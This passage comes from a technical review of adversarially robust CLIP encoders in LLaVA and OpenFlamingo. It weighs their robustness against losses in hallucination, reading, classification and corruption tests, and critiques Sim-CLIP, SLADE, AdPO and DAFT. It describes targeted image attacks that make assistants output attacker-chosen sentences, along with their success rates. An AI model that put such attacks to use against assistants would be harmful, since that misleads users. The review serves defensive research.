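| Encoder or assistant | Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) | *Double Visual Defense* (2025) | Malik and colleagues (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 84.5 | 85.9 | 86.4 |
| FARE-4 | 76.3 | 77.8 | 77.1 |
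| TeCoA-4 | 72.2 | 75.0 | – |
| Sim-CLIP-4 | – | – | 74.3 |
| Trained around a robust encoder | – | 84.8 | 83.4 |
| Trained on attacked images as well | – | 83.0–84.2 | 83.8–84.8 |

FARE-4 loses 8 or 9 points in all three papers. Image resolution doesn't explain the loss, because it is no smaller in the 2026 results, where FARE-4 and CLIP used the same resolution. In *Double Visual Defense*, FARE-4 does best on the adversarial version and worst on the random one, unlike every other model in the table. Those two scores are probably reversed, which would not affect the mean.

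The assistants trained around a robust encoder lose only 1 to 3 points on POPE, although they withstand attacks much better than LLaVA with FARE-4. An assistant can therefore be robust without losing 8 points. The encoder in *Double Visual Defense* is larger than CLIP's ViT-L/14, which may have helped, but the one Malik and colleagues used is the same size as ViT-L/14.

The remaining possible explanations are how FARE-4 was made and how well it fits the language model. *Double Visual Defense* hypothesizes that brief fine-tuning on ImageNet makes an encoder overfit to that dataset. Its zero-shot results are consistent with this, since FARE-4 loses about 5 points of accuracy on ImageNet but 25 on ObjectNet, another collection of photographs of objects. The encoders in the more successful assistants were adversarially trained on far larger and more varied collections of captioned images.

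A poor fit with the language model can explain only part of the loss. TeCoA-2 and FARE-4 have almost the same POPE score, yet the squared distance between TeCoA-2's embeddings of clean images and the original CLIP's is about five times as large as FARE-4's. If the poor fit were the whole problem, TeCoA-2 should score much lower. It was trained against smaller perturbations than FARE-4, and perhaps it makes up for the poor fit by preserving more of the picture. Doubling the perturbation size in training from 2/255 to 4/255 lowers FARE's score by 4.5 points and TeCoA's by 3.7, so at least with these methods, more robustness means more errors.

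Comparing FARE-4 swapped into LLaVA without retraining to FARE-4 in a LLaVA trained around it would help separate the two causes. The 2026 figure may already come from a LLaVA trained around FARE-4. If so, retraining the language model recovers very little, and the missing information is probably lost in the encoder.

Malik and colleagues also claim that robustness training "improves semantic grounding rather than degrading it". This is true relative to FARE-4 and Sim-CLIP-4, but the original CLIP still has the highest score in their table. Adding attacked images to the assistant's training raised their mean score by 0.4 or 1.4 points, depending on the training stages, but lowered the mean in *Double Visual Defense* by 0.6 or 1.8 points. Neither paper gives a good reason to expect this training to reduce hallucinations.

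The retrained assistants may also make different kinds of errors. The best one in the 2026 paper scores 0.3 points below the original CLIP on the random version of POPE, 1.1 below on the popular version and 3.2 below on the adversarial version. This uneven pattern, which FARE-4 doesn't show, suggests that the assistant's remaining losses come mostly from accepting plausible objects that aren't in the image.

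### Colours, numbers and attacked images

POPE tests only whether a model can tell if an object is present. Li and colleagues left errors about number, attributes and position to later work, and *H-POPE* (2024), which extends the test, describes the original as a measure of coarse-grained hallucination. The MME-Hall question set tests counting, position and colour as well as existence, according to *Generate, but Verify* (2025).

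MME-Hall is part of a larger benchmark, MME. *Double Visual Defense* gives scores for MME's perception questions as a whole. LLaVA scores 1,511 with the original CLIP, 1,293 with FARE-4 and 1,187 with TeCoA-4, and the retrained assistants score between 1,326 and 1,442. The ranking is the same as on POPE. But the total also covers other kinds of perception, so it doesn't show whether the swap makes LLaVA more likely to get a colour or a count wrong.

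All the POPE scores above are for unperturbed images. The closest evidence about hallucination under attack comes from failed targeted attacks. *Double Visual Defense* describes attempts to make LLaVA produce six particular sentences, with ten images for each. When LLaVA used FARE-4, no attempt succeeded at 4/255, but its captions averaged only 80.4 CIDEr, compared with 121.1 for an assistant trained with a robust encoder. At 8/255, the averages were 57.9 and 103.5.

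CIDEr doesn't distinguish a vague caption from an invented one, but some of the captions were invented. In one example from Schlarmann and colleagues, the attacker wanted LLaVA to announce a stock market crash. Before the attack, LLaVA with FARE-4 correctly described the picture, which showed a skier in a red jacket on a snowy hill. Afterwards it described a man standing in front of a computer screen. This counts as a successful defence because the attacker's sentence did not appear, but the user still gets a fluent description of something that isn't in the picture.

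## What does the swap cost on ordinary images?

LLaVA's 8-point loss on POPE with FARE-4 is part of a more general loss on ordinary images. Few of the images an assistant receives come from an attacker, but the robust encoder processes all of them, so a small loss on ordinary images can outweigh the protection. Schlarmann and colleagues ran the seven-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 on all the unperturbed images in their four test sets. The percentages are LLaVA's losses with each encoder, relative to its score with the original CLIP.

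| Encoder | COCO | Flickr30k | TextVQA | VQAv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 77.5 | 37.1 | 74.5 |
| FARE-2 | 109.9 (−5%) | 71.1 (−8%) | 31.9 (−14%) | 71.7 (−4%) |
| FARE-4 | 102.4 (−11%) | 61.6 (−21%) | 27.6 (−26%) | 68.3 (−8%) |
| TeCoA-4 | 88.3 (−24%) | 48.6 (−37%) | 20.7 (−44%) | 63.2 (−15%) |

TeCoA-4 costs about twice as much as FARE-4, as one would expect from an encoder whose training lets its vectors drift away from CLIP's.

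FARE-4's loss on VQAv2 looks small partly because LLaVA can guess many of the answers without using the image. Suppose it would score roughly 38.4% from the questions alone, which is what it scored when Mei and colleagues attacked the original encoder. The image then adds about 36 points, and FARE-4's loss of 6.2 points would be 17% of that.

Caption errors often involve small objects. For one unperturbed photograph, LLaVA with the original CLIP described a person in gloves holding a vial of liquid, but with FARE-4 it described the person as holding a box. For another, the description changed from a hospital bed with a blue sheet and a monitor to a computer monitor on a table.

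### When is the protection worth the cost?

FARE-2 keeps more clean performance than FARE-4 but gives up robustness at 4/255, where LLaVA scores 23.0% on VQAv2 with FARE-2 and 30.5% with FARE-4. Which encoder is best depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose an attacker has altered a share $p$ of the images at 4/255. With the original CLIP, LLaVA answers none of the questions about those images correctly, so FARE-4 breaks even when

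$$74.5(1-p) = 68.3(1-p) + 30.5p$$

which gives $p \approx 0.17$. By the same calculation, FARE-2 overtakes the original CLIP when 11% of images are attacked, and FARE-4 overtakes FARE-2 at 31%.

Hardly any assistant will face attacks on one image in nine, let alone one in three. If all wrong answers were equally bad, most users would be better off keeping the original CLIP. The swap therefore makes sense for most users only if some attacks do far more harm than an ordinary mistake, for example by making LLaVA send the user to a fraudulent website.

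Schlarmann and colleagues tested such targeted attacks with six target sentences and 25 images for each, using 10,000 steps of APGD. All 150 attempts succeeded against the original CLIP, even at 2/255. Against FARE-2, none succeeded at 2/255 and three did at 4/255. Against FARE-4, none succeeded at either level. A difference of three in 150 could easily be chance, so someone who mainly fears targeted attacks gets nearly the same protection from FARE-2, with about half the loss in performance on ordinary images. Neither encoder is safe against larger changes, since Malik and colleagues found that targeted attacks at 8/255 largely succeed even against FARE-4.

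In their conclusion, Schlarmann and colleagues recommend their encoders for practical use because most users won't give up ordinary performance for robustness. That argument is stronger for FARE-2 than for FARE-4, which lowers LLaVA's TextVQA score by a quarter.

### Why does reading suffer most?

TextVQA, which tests reading, has the largest relative loss with every robust encoder in the table. The same is true in other assistants, which lose the following shares of their clean scores when FARE-4 replaces the original CLIP.

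| Assistant | COCO | Flickr30k | TextVQA | VQAv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B (2024) | 11% | 21% | 26% | 8% |
| LLaVA-13B (2024) | 15% | 20% | 26% | 8% |
| OpenFlamingo (2024) | 7% | 14% | 22% | 5% |
| LLaVA-7B, FARE-4 trained at 336 pixels (2026) | 10% | 16% | 28% | 11% |
| LLaVA-7B, fully fine-tuned around FARE-4 (2026) | 7% | 19% | 26% | 12% |

The first three rows come from Schlarmann and colleagues and the last two from Malik and colleagues, who used 500 images per dataset. A larger language model doesn't make up for the weaker encoder. On COCO, LLaVA-13B scores 3.6 points higher than LLaVA-7B with the original CLIP but 1.0 point lower with FARE-4.

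LLaVA's TextVQA score fell from 42.9 with the original CLIP to 31.0 with a version of FARE-4 that Malik and colleagues trained at 336 pixels, the resolution LLaVA-1.5 normally uses. FARE-4 was first trained on 224-pixel images, in which small writing is harder to read. That mismatch may contribute to the loss, but the drop at 336 pixels suggests it isn't the only cause.

A mismatch in resolution may still do harm. LLaVA with the original CLIP scored only 37.1 on TextVQA in the 2024 tests, which may mean that those tests ran LLaVA itself at 224 pixels. In that case, neither group measured the effect of putting an encoder trained at 224 pixels into an assistant that runs at 336. But the loss in reading is about the same in both sets of results, so a mismatch can't be the main cause.

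A poor fit between the encoder and the language model is not the cause either, because the fully fine-tuned LLaVA in the last row of the table still lost 26% on TextVQA. The language model apparently can't learn to read the writing in images from FARE-4's vectors, so the vectors probably lack the necessary detail.

Fine-tuning on ImageNet is the most likely reason LLaVA gets worse at reading text in images. Malik and colleagues tested two versions of a large encoder that had been adversarially trained on captioned images from the web. With the first version, LLaVA scored 42.3 on TextVQA, almost as much as with the original CLIP, so a robust encoder can preserve the information needed to read text. The second version had additional adversarial fine-tuning on ImageNet, and with it LLaVA scored only 21.0. The COCO score fell much less, from 122.7 to 106.3.

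The comparison isn't exact, because that encoder learned ImageNet's class labels during fine-tuning and FARE doesn't use labels. This may be why FARE-4 loses about a quarter of the TextVQA score rather than half. Both methods train on the same photographs, though, which mostly show animals and objects. FARE's loss only keeps the vectors close to CLIP's on the images it trains on, so it probably does little to preserve the differences between written words. Training on pictures of signs and documents as well might preserve more of LLaVA's ability to read text.

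FARE's loss could also contribute, since it constrains only the class token. Schlarmann and colleagues ran trials with all tokens, but they didn't report results for reading separately, so the trials don't rule this out.

### Which kinds of image suffer?

Zero-shot classification tests the encoder without a language model, which makes it easier to see where accuracy is lost. Schlarmann and colleagues used 13 datasets besides ImageNet. The table gives accuracy in percent on unperturbed images for nine of them, and the average over all 13.

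| Dataset | Original CLIP | FARE-2 | FARE-4 | TeCoA-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CalTech (everyday objects) | 83.3 | 84.8 | 84.7 | 78.4 |
| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) | 59.6 | 59.7 | 56.7 | 54.2 |
| STL-10 (animals and vehicles) | 99.3 | 98.5 | 96.0 | 93.4 |
| OxfordPets (cat and dog breeds) | 93.2 | 91.1 | 87.1 | 76.1 |
| FGVC (aircraft models) | 31.8 | 26.7 | 22.0 | 11.8 |
| Cars (car models) | 77.9 | 70.5 | 63.8 | 37.9 |
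| CIFAR10 (tiny pictures) | 95.2 | 89.5 | 77.7 | 79.6 |
| Flowers (flower species) | 79.2 | 70.6 | 58.1 | 38.4 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 62.6 | 25.4 | 18.3 | 22.5 |
| Average of all 13 | 73.1 | 67.0 | 61.1 | 54.2 |

FARE-4 loses 12 points on average, but the loss varies widely across datasets. More than a quarter of the total comes from EuroSAT, a set of satellite images showing ten types of land use. Guessing would get about 10% right, and FARE-4 gets 18.3%. Even FARE-2, which loses little in LLaVA, loses 37 points on EuroSAT. These results are a strong reason to test either encoder before using it on satellite images.

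On CalTech, by contrast, FARE-4 is slightly better than the original CLIP. It also does well on ImageNet-Sketch, which contains drawings of ImageNet's categories, so an unfamiliar style does not by itself cause a large drop in performance.

FARE-4 loses less accuracy on some fine distinctions than on others. It drops 6 points on cat and dog breeds, 14 on car models and 21 on flower species. ImageNet, which it was trained on, includes more than a hundred dog breeds but very few kinds of flower. FARE-4 seems to keep the distinctions that its training images contain and blur others, which fits the explanation for why it reads text poorly.

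Accuracy drops on CIFAR10 for a different reason, the low resolution of its pictures. FARE-4 loses 17.5 points on CIFAR10 but only 3 on STL-10, which shares nine of CIFAR10's ten categories. The main difference is that CIFAR10 pictures are 32 pixels wide and STL-10 pictures are 96. A 32-pixel picture is very blurry when enlarged to the encoder's input size.

These scores don't carry over directly to LLaVA, because they depend on the class token, while LLaVA uses the patch vectors, which could be better or worse than the table suggests.

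### Blur, noise and fog

Malik and colleagues tested whether an encoder that withstands deliberate changes to an image also copes better with accidental ones. They used 15 common kinds of image corruption, each at five levels of severity, and report how much of its score LLaVA loses between the mildest and the most severe level. The table gives six of the 15.

| Corruption | COCO, CLIP | COCO, FARE-4 | VQAv2, CLIP | VQAv2, FARE-4 |
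|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low contrast | 31% | 94% | 13% | 31% |
| Fog | 14% | 84% | 8% | 21% |
| Defocus blur | 27% | 61% | 15% | 20% |
| Gaussian noise | 34% | 56% | 19% | 24% |
| Snow | 14% | 50% | 7% | 19% |
| JPEG compression | 11% | 8% | 10% | 2% |

FARE-4 makes LLaVA more sensitive to most corruptions. On COCO, LLaVA loses more with FARE-4 than with the original CLIP on 13 of the 15 corruptions, and the average loss is 52%, compared with 24%. The difference is smaller on VQAv2, where the averages are 18% and 13%, which may again be because LLaVA can guess many of the answers. JPEG compression is the only corruption that FARE-4 handles better on all three of COCO, VQAv2 and OK-VQA. It usually makes many slight changes to pixel values, similar to the changes FARE-4 was trained to resist.

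Fog and low contrast may be so harmful because adversarial training to withstand changes of 4/255 makes an encoder less sensitive to faint differences between pixels. When fog or low contrast makes all the differences in a picture faint, the encoder may miss the picture's content as well. Results for other robust encoders partly support this. An encoder of the same size as CLIP's, adversarially trained on web images, also lost 95% on COCO at low contrast and 61% in fog, but only 23% in snow. Low contrast thus seems to be a problem for robust encoders in general, while the trouble with snow seems to have more to do with FARE-4.

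These figures compare severe corruption with mild corruption, not with clean images, so an encoder that had already lost a lot at the mildest level would look better than it is. Malik and colleagues don't give the underlying scores. If LLaVA scored about as well under mild noise as on clean COCO images, it would score about 80 points under severe noise with the original CLIP and 48 with FARE-4. Like the other 2026 results for FARE-4, these may not come from a plain swap. Still, the differences on COCO are large enough that anyone planning to use FARE-4 outdoors or with poor cameras should test it on such images.

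### Does reasoning survive?

Schlarmann and colleagues also tested LLaVA on the questions with images in ScienceQA, a collection of school science questions. For each one, the assistant receives an explanation of a concept, a question and a picture. LLaVA scored 64.5% with the original CLIP, 63.4% with FARE-2, 62.3% with FARE-4 and 59.9% with TeCoA-4. The researchers conclude that FARE does not reduce an assistant's ability to solve reasoning tasks.

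The language model does the reasoning and the swap leaves it unchanged, so the swap can lower accuracy only by giving it worse information about the picture. Whether a drop of 2.2 points is small therefore depends on how many questions LLaVA could answer without the picture, which Schlarmann and colleagues don't report. If it could answer 40%, the picture would add 24.5 points and FARE-4 would lose 9% of that gain. If it could answer 58%, the picture would add only 6.5 points and FARE-4 would lose a third of the gain.

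Models can score this high without a picture on other benchmarks too. *MMGist* (2026) gave models only the text of the questions in AI2D, a test about science diagrams, and they answered 66.7% correctly. On MMMU, which requires expert knowledge, they scored 51.2%. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) measured how much the image improves the accuracy of five commercial and open models. The gain ranged from 1.2 points on a set of medical questions to 77.3 points on DocVQA, which asks about scanned documents. These results are exploratory and come from newer models, and they can't replace LLaVA's own score on ScienceQA.

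The TeCoA-4 result is better evidence that ScienceQA depends little on the picture. With that encoder, LLaVA loses 24% of its COCO score and 44% of its TextVQA score, but only 7% of its ScienceQA score. Since the ScienceQA score drops so little even when the other two drop this much, it can't show that FARE-4 preserves reasoning about images. Running LLaVA on the same questions with a blank picture would show how much of the 64.5% comes from the text alone.

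## Do later fine-tuning methods improve on FARE?

Since 2024, several groups have looked for a training objective that reduces performance on ordinary images less than FARE does or resists attacks better. Their methods change only CLIP's image encoder, so the new encoder can replace the original in an already trained LLaVA or OpenFlamingo. In Sim-CLIP, Hossain and Imteaj compare the directions of vectors instead of the distance between them, and in SLADE they extend the idea to parts of the image. In *AdPO* (2025), Liu, Gui and colleagues judge the encoder by the text that a small assistant writes with it, and they revised the method in 2026. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* presents DAFT, which adds captions to FARE's loss.

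In its own paper, each method beats FARE under attack. The table gives LLaVA's COCO scores, first on clean images and then under attack at 4/255.

| New method | Original CLIP | FARE | New method's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sim-CLIP-4 | 121.9 / 13.5 | 119.4 / 83.5 | 122.3 / 90.3 |
| SLADE-4 (LLaVA-13B) | 125.9 / 17.5 | 124.4 / 90.5 | 126.3 / 96.3 |
| AdPO-4 (2025) | 115.5 / 3.1 | 102.4 / 40.9 | 109.2 / 47.8 |
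| AdPO-2 (2026) | 115.5 / 3.1 | 109.9 / 31.0 | 115.3 / 47.6 |
| DAFT | 121.6 / 4.1 | 107.8 / 45.2 | 105.3 / 48.1 |

The new methods can't be ranked from this table, because FARE's score under attack ranges from 31.0 to 90.5. Part of that range comes from the training budget, which was 2/255 for the FARE encoder in the fourth row and 4/255 in the others, but most must come from differences between the tests. Each method can only be compared with FARE within its own row, and even that comparison depends on how the paper obtained FARE's score.

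### Sim-CLIP compares directions

FARE pulls the vector of an attacked image towards the vector that a frozen copy of the original CLIP gives for the clean image. Sim-CLIP has no frozen copy. The program passes the clean image and an attacked version through the encoder it is training, which gives two vectors, $u$ for the clean image and $v$ for the attacked one. The loss is

$$L_{\text{Sim-CLIP}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\cos\big(v, \mathrm{sg}(u)\big) + \cos\big(u, \mathrm{sg}(v)\big)\Big]$$

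Here, sg stands for stop-gradient, which means that the program treats the vector in brackets as fixed when computing the weight updates. The first term therefore turns the attacked image's vector towards the clean one, and the second turns the clean image's vector towards the attacked one.

SLADE uses the stop-gradient because a useless encoder, one that gives every image the same vector, would reach the lowest possible loss, −1. When Hossain and Imteaj removed the stop-gradient, the loss fell to −1 early in training. FARE doesn't need one because its frozen targets differ from image to image.

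The rest of the recipe is nearly FARE's, with batches of 64 images instead of 128. (The paper's formula for the training attack uses the image's true label, although the text says that training discards the labels.)

Hossain and Imteaj give two reasons for preferring cosine similarity, and neither is convincing. They argue that in a space with many dimensions the distances between points become nearly equal, so that distance no longer separates similar images from dissimilar ones. But for vectors of length 1,

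$$\|u - v\|^2 = 2 - 2\cos(u, v)$$

so if the distances are hard to tell apart, the cosines are too. They also say that a squared-distance loss favours pixel-level similarity. That would be a fair complaint about a loss on pixels, but FARE compares embeddings.

The main changes in Sim-CLIP are that the loss ignores vector length and the reference moves along with the encoder. Only the starting weights and the low learning rate, not the loss, keep the vectors near those of the original CLIP. Sim-CLIP's encoder would therefore probably fit LLaVA's projection layer less well than FARE's, and lose more performance on clean images.

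The paper reports that LLaVA performs better with Sim-CLIP-4 than with FARE-4. On clean OK-VQA questions, LLaVA scores 58.6% with Sim-CLIP-4, 53.5% with FARE-4 and 57.3% with the original CLIP. Under attack at 8/255, Sim-CLIP-4 leads FARE-4 by 22.3% to 15.3% on OK-VQA and by 44.3 to 41.6 on COCO.

These scores call for caution for several reasons. The paper doesn't name its untargeted attack, and the original CLIP keeps 13.5 on COCO at 4/255, compared with 3.1 in the tests by Schlarmann and colleagues, so the attack was probably weaker. A weak attack can't explain the clean scores. With FARE-4, LLaVA loses only 2% of its clean COCO score here, while Schlarmann and colleagues, Malik and colleagues and the DAFT paper all found a loss of 10% or 11%. FARE-2 beats the original CLIP on clean COCO images, by 123.5 to 121.9, which contradicts the paper's claim that the original CLIP does best on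 clean inputs. The OpenFlamingo results may also contain a mix-up, because the original CLIP's scores for OK-VQA (48.5 on clean images, 1.8 at 2/255 and 0.0 at 4/255) are the same as those Liu and colleagues list for VQAv2, a different set of questions.

Two other groups have compared Sim-CLIP with FARE. Malik and colleagues retrained both at 336 pixels with the official code. These are LLaVA's scores on clean images and under the ensemble attack at 8/255.

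| Test | FARE-4, clean | Sim-CLIP-4, clean | FARE-4, attacked | Sim-CLIP-4, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 108.7 | 106.8 | 17.9 | 15.0 |
| Flickr30k | 66.4 | 64.5 | 8.2 | 7.4 |
| VQAv2 | 67.1 | 65.1 | 19.1 | 21.8 |
| OK-VQA | 52.4 | 53.0 | 8.1 | 12.8 |
| TextVQA | 31.0 | 24.9 | 5.7 | 4.7 |
| VizWiz | 43.7 | 42.5 | 23.9 | 13.2 |

On average, Sim-CLIP-4 is 1.9 CIDEr points behind FARE-4 on attacked captions and 1.1 points behind on attacked questions. The gap on questions is entirely due to VizWiz, a collection of photographs and questions from blind people. Without it, Sim-CLIP-4 would lead by about two points. The clearest difference is in reading text in images, where LLaVA loses 42% of its clean TextVQA score with Sim-CLIP-4 and 28% with FARE-4. One would expect this kind of damage from an encoder with no fixed target.

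The other comparison, in the revised *AdPO* paper, uses encoders trained at 2/255. Sim-CLIP is ahead of FARE on all four datasets, clean and attacked, but never by more than 1.3 points. Both groups tested Sim-CLIP as a baseline for their own methods, so neither had a reason to favour either encoder. Their results suggest that the two encoders are about equally robust, and that the larger lead reported in the Sim-CLIP paper is specific to that paper's tests.

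### SLADE adds parts of the image

SLADE keeps the stop-gradient and uses two alignment terms, one for the image as a whole and one for patches of it. A weight λ sets the balance:

$$L_{\text{SLADE}} = \lambda L_{\text{patch}} + (1-\lambda) L_{\text{global}}$$

Hossain and Imteaj trained encoders with different values of λ for one epoch and tested them on 500 COCO images. The best value was 0.6 in both LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, and scores fell towards either end of the range. They explain that the global term alone misses fine detail and the patch term alone loses the overall meaning.

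SLADE's patch term may not fix a weakness in FARE, whose loss covers only the class token even though LLaVA uses the patch vectors. Hossain and Imteaj tried patches of 16 × 16 and 32 × 32, but ViT-L/14 uses patches of 14 × 14. SLADE therefore seems to divide the image differently from ViT-L/14, so its patch term does not necessarily constrain the vectors that LLaVA receives. They chose the larger patches because the smaller ones raised the COCO score under attack by only 0.6 points and took more memory and computing time.

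In the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA at 4/255, SLADE-4 leads FARE-4 on all four datasets, by 5.8 points on COCO, 3.8 on Flickr30k, 3.7 on OK-VQA and 3.3 on VizWiz. But as in the Sim-CLIP paper, FARE-4 lowers clean scores oddly little. This LLaVA loses 1% of its clean COCO score, compared with 15% in the tests by Schlarmann and colleagues. With so small a drop for FARE-4, these tests can't show whether SLADE reduces clean performance less.

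The targeted attacks are more informative, because success is easier to define. With 20,000 steps of APGD at 4/255, twice as many as Schlarmann and colleagues used, none of 20 attempts succeeded against either SLADE-4 or FARE-4, while three succeeded against TeCoA-4. LLaVA's captions for the attacked images scored 89.1 with SLADE-4 and 82.7 with FARE-4. The two encoders performed almost equally on images made to fool OpenFlamingo and then transferred to LLaVA. LLaVA-7B scored 108.8 with SLADE-4 and 108.2 with FARE-4, and LLaVA-13B scored slightly higher with FARE-4.

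### AdPO trains the encoder through a language model

AdPO defines damage by changes in what an assistant writes, whereas FARE, Sim-CLIP and SLADE define it by changes in the encoder's vectors. Running a full LLaVA during training would take a lot of compute, so Liu and colleagues use a small assistant that joins CLIP ViT-L/14 to OpenELM, a language model with 450 million parameters. Training changes only the encoder's weights. They then put the encoder into LLaVA-7B or OpenFlamingo, neither of which they used in training.

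AdPO adapts direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way of training language models on pairs of a better and a worse answer. It generates these pairs without human labels. For each ImageNet picture $x$, it computes an attacked version $x'$ with FARE's attack, which pushes the picture's vector as far as possible from the original CLIP's. The small assistant then answers a question $t$, such as "What is the content of the image?", about both versions. AdPO treats the answer about the clean picture, $y^{+}$, as the better one and the answer about the attacked picture, $y^{-}$, as the worse one.

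Let $p$ be the probability that the small assistant assigns to a text with the encoder in training, and $p_0$ the probability with the original encoder. The preference loss for one picture is

$$L_{\text{pref}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{p(y^{+} \mid x, t)}{p_0(y^{+} \mid x, t)} - \beta \log \frac{p(y^{-} \mid x', t)}{p_0(y^{-} \mid x', t)}\right)$$

The first fraction shows how much more likely the good answer to the clean picture has become since training began. The second shows the same for the bad answer to the attacked picture. The function $\sigma$ maps the difference to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$, which Liu and colleagues set to 0.1, controls how strongly the difference affects the loss. At the start both fractions are 1, so the difference is 0 and the loss is $-\log \tfrac{1}{2} \approx 0.69$. The loss falls when the good answer becomes more likely or the bad one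 less likely.

This loss never asks for the good answer to the attacked picture. An encoder could satisfy it by replacing one wrong caption with another. AdPO therefore adds a second loss, the negative log-probability of the good answer given the attacked picture, summed over its tokens:

$$L_{\text{adv}} = -\sum_{l} \log p(y^{+}_l \mid y^{+}_{<l}, x', t)$$

The full objective is

$$L_{\text{AdPO}} = L_{\text{pref}} + \lambda L_{\text{adv}}$$

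with λ = 1. This λ has nothing to do with SLADE's, and the first version of the paper contradicts itself about its effect. The method section says that a larger λ helps under attack and a smaller one helps on clean images, while the experiments section says the reverse. In the revised version, *AdPO* (Liu, Gui and colleagues, 2026), a larger λ improves robustness and hardly affects clean performance, which makes more sense given what the second loss does.

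AdPO's preference loss also lacks the justification that DPO's derivation provides, though the loss may still work well. DPO derives its formula from a reward that contains an unknown term depending only on the input. The term cancels when both answers belong to the same input, but AdPO's inputs are two different pictures, so the term remains.

The revised version changes the second loss as well. It multiplies each token's log-probability by the probability itself, held fixed with a stop-gradient. Writing $p_l$ for the probability of token $l$ in the sum above, the new loss is

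$$L_{\text{adv}}^{2026} = -\sum_{l} \mathrm{sg}(p_l) \log p_l$$

The ordinary loss gives unlikely tokens the most weight, because the gradient of $\log p_l$ is the gradient of $p_l$ divided by $p_l$. For a token with a probability of 0.01, that division makes the gradient 100 times as large. The new weight cancels the division. Liu and colleagues use it because ordinary fine-tuning tends to overfit. However, it also weakens the training signal for the tokens that an attack has made least likely, which are often the ones that most need correcting.

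### How much of AdPO's gain is real?

In 2025, AdPO improved clearly on FARE in captioning but had little advantage in question answering. AdPO-4 scored 6.8 points higher than FARE-4 on clean COCO images and 6.9 points higher under attack at 4/255. It led by 1.9 points on attacked VQAv2 questions but trailed by 0.8 on attacked TextVQA questions. In OpenFlamingo, AdPO-4 scored 77.1 on clean COCO images and 25.9 under attack at 4/255, compared with 74.1 and 22.8 for FARE-4. OpenFlamingo connects its encoder differently from the small assistant used in training, so the encoder's gains don't seem tied to one design. But AdPO-2 was more robust than AdPO-4 on every dataset in OpenFlamingo, even at 4/255, contrary to the paper's statement that AdPO-4 is the more robust of the two.

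The 2026 scores are far better. They are for an encoder trained at 2/255, with FARE-2 for comparison.

| LLaVA's score | FARE-2 | AdPO-2 (2025) | AdPO-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2, clean | 71.7 | 71.9 | 73.6 |
| VQAv2, 2/255 | 34.9 | 34.1 | 52.3 |
| VQAv2, 4/255 | 23.0 | 23.1 | 37.6 |
| TextVQA, clean | 31.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| TextVQA, 2/255 | 14.7 | 16.5 | 24.2 |
| TextVQA, 4/255 | 9.1 | 10.2 | 17.6 |

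If these results hold, AdPO would make the swap attractive to many more users. LLaVA would lose less than one point on clean VQAv2 questions and score 37.6% under attack at 4/255. FARE-4 was worth using only if at least 17% of images were attacked, and by the same calculation the AdPO encoder would be worth using at about 2%. Unlike Sim-CLIP and DAFT, it would also remove most of the damage to reading.

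However, an 18-point gain on VQAv2 at 2/255 is a lot to attribute to a new weight on each token, and some of it could come from the evaluation. Both AdPO papers list the same FARE and TeCoA scores that Schlarmann and colleagues published, so Liu and colleagues probably copied them and ran the attack only on their own encoder. They describe that attack as 100 steps of APGD against correct captions, dropping images that are already broken. For questions, the attack behind the FARE scores also included targeted runs, which the AdPO papers do not mention when they describe their untargeted test. If Liu and colleagues left those runs out, AdPO faced a weaker attack than FARE did, and the difference would be largest on questions.

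Malik and colleagues tested AdPO under the ensemble attack on COCO and VQAv2, at 4/255 and 8/255. They found that AdPO improves on FARE-4 on clean images and under attack, but that the two "remain similarly limited" under the ensemble. This fits the small VQAv2 gain in the 2025 version of the AdPO paper better than the large gain in the 2026 version. Malik and colleagues were comparing AdPO with their own assistant, so a modest result for AdPO suited their argument, but the result still confirms a gain over FARE. The size of that gain remains unsettled because the two versions of the AdPO paper report such different scores.

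### DAFT adds captions to FARE's loss

DAFT keeps FARE's loss whole and adds a term for captions. The program draws a batch of 64 COCO images, each with a caption. With $\phi$ for the encoder in training, $\phi_0$ for the original and $\psi$ for CLIP's text encoder, the loss for an image $x$ and its attacked version $x'$ is

$$L_{\text{DAFT}} = \max\Big(0,\; \cos\big(\phi(x'), \psi(c^{-})\big) - \cos\big(\phi(x'), \psi(c^{+})\big) + a\Big) + \gamma \,\big\|\phi_0(x) - \phi(x')\big\|^2$$

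Here $c^{+}$ is the image's own caption, and $c^{-}$ is whichever of the other 63 captions in the batch is most similar to the attacked image. The margin $a$, set to 0.2, is how much more similar the attacked image should be to $c^{+}$ than to $c^{-}$. If its similarity is 0.25 to $c^{+}$ and 0.20 to $c^{-}$, the first term is 0.20 − 0.25 + 0.2 = 0.15. The term is zero once the difference reaches 0.2. The last term is FARE's squared distance, weighted by $\gamma = 0.5$. The training attack maximises the whole expression, so it pushes the image away from both its caption and its original vector.

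The margin is hard to meet. In tests by Waseda and colleagues, even clean images averaged a similarity of only 0.313 with their captions under the original CLIP. At that average, the closest rival's similarity would have to stay below about 0.11 for the caption term to fall to zero. The term therefore probably keeps pulling the encoder away from the original CLIP, which may be why DAFT does slightly worse than FARE on clean images.

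In the paper, every method was trained on COCO, and 1,000 images per dataset were attacked. The attack runs APGD in half precision, then in single precision on the images where the first pass failed. These are LLaVA's averages over two caption datasets and four question sets.

| Budget | Captions, FARE | Captions, DAFT | Questions, FARE | Questions, DAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 82.7 | 80.8 | 48.1 | 47.5 |
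| 2/255 | 39.2 | 41.5 | 29.0 | 30.1 |
| 4/255 | 30.6 | 32.7 | 23.6 | 24.5 |
| 8/255 | 18.8 | 20.6 | 15.2 | 16.6 |

DAFT gains about two CIDEr points and one point of accuracy under attack, and loses about as much on clean captions. With 4,000 questions in all, chance could move the difference between two encoders by nearly two points, so no single accuracy gain is strong evidence. DAFT's consistent lead is better evidence. It holds at all three attack budgets and also in OpenFlamingo, where DAFT's averages at 4/255 are 25.5 for captions and 17.3% for questions, compared with 23.8 and 16.5% for FARE. The paper says that DAFT does especially well on TextVQA in OpenFlamingo, but FARE scores higher there at both budgets in the paper's own table. Each training step takes only about 2% longer with DAFT than with FARE.

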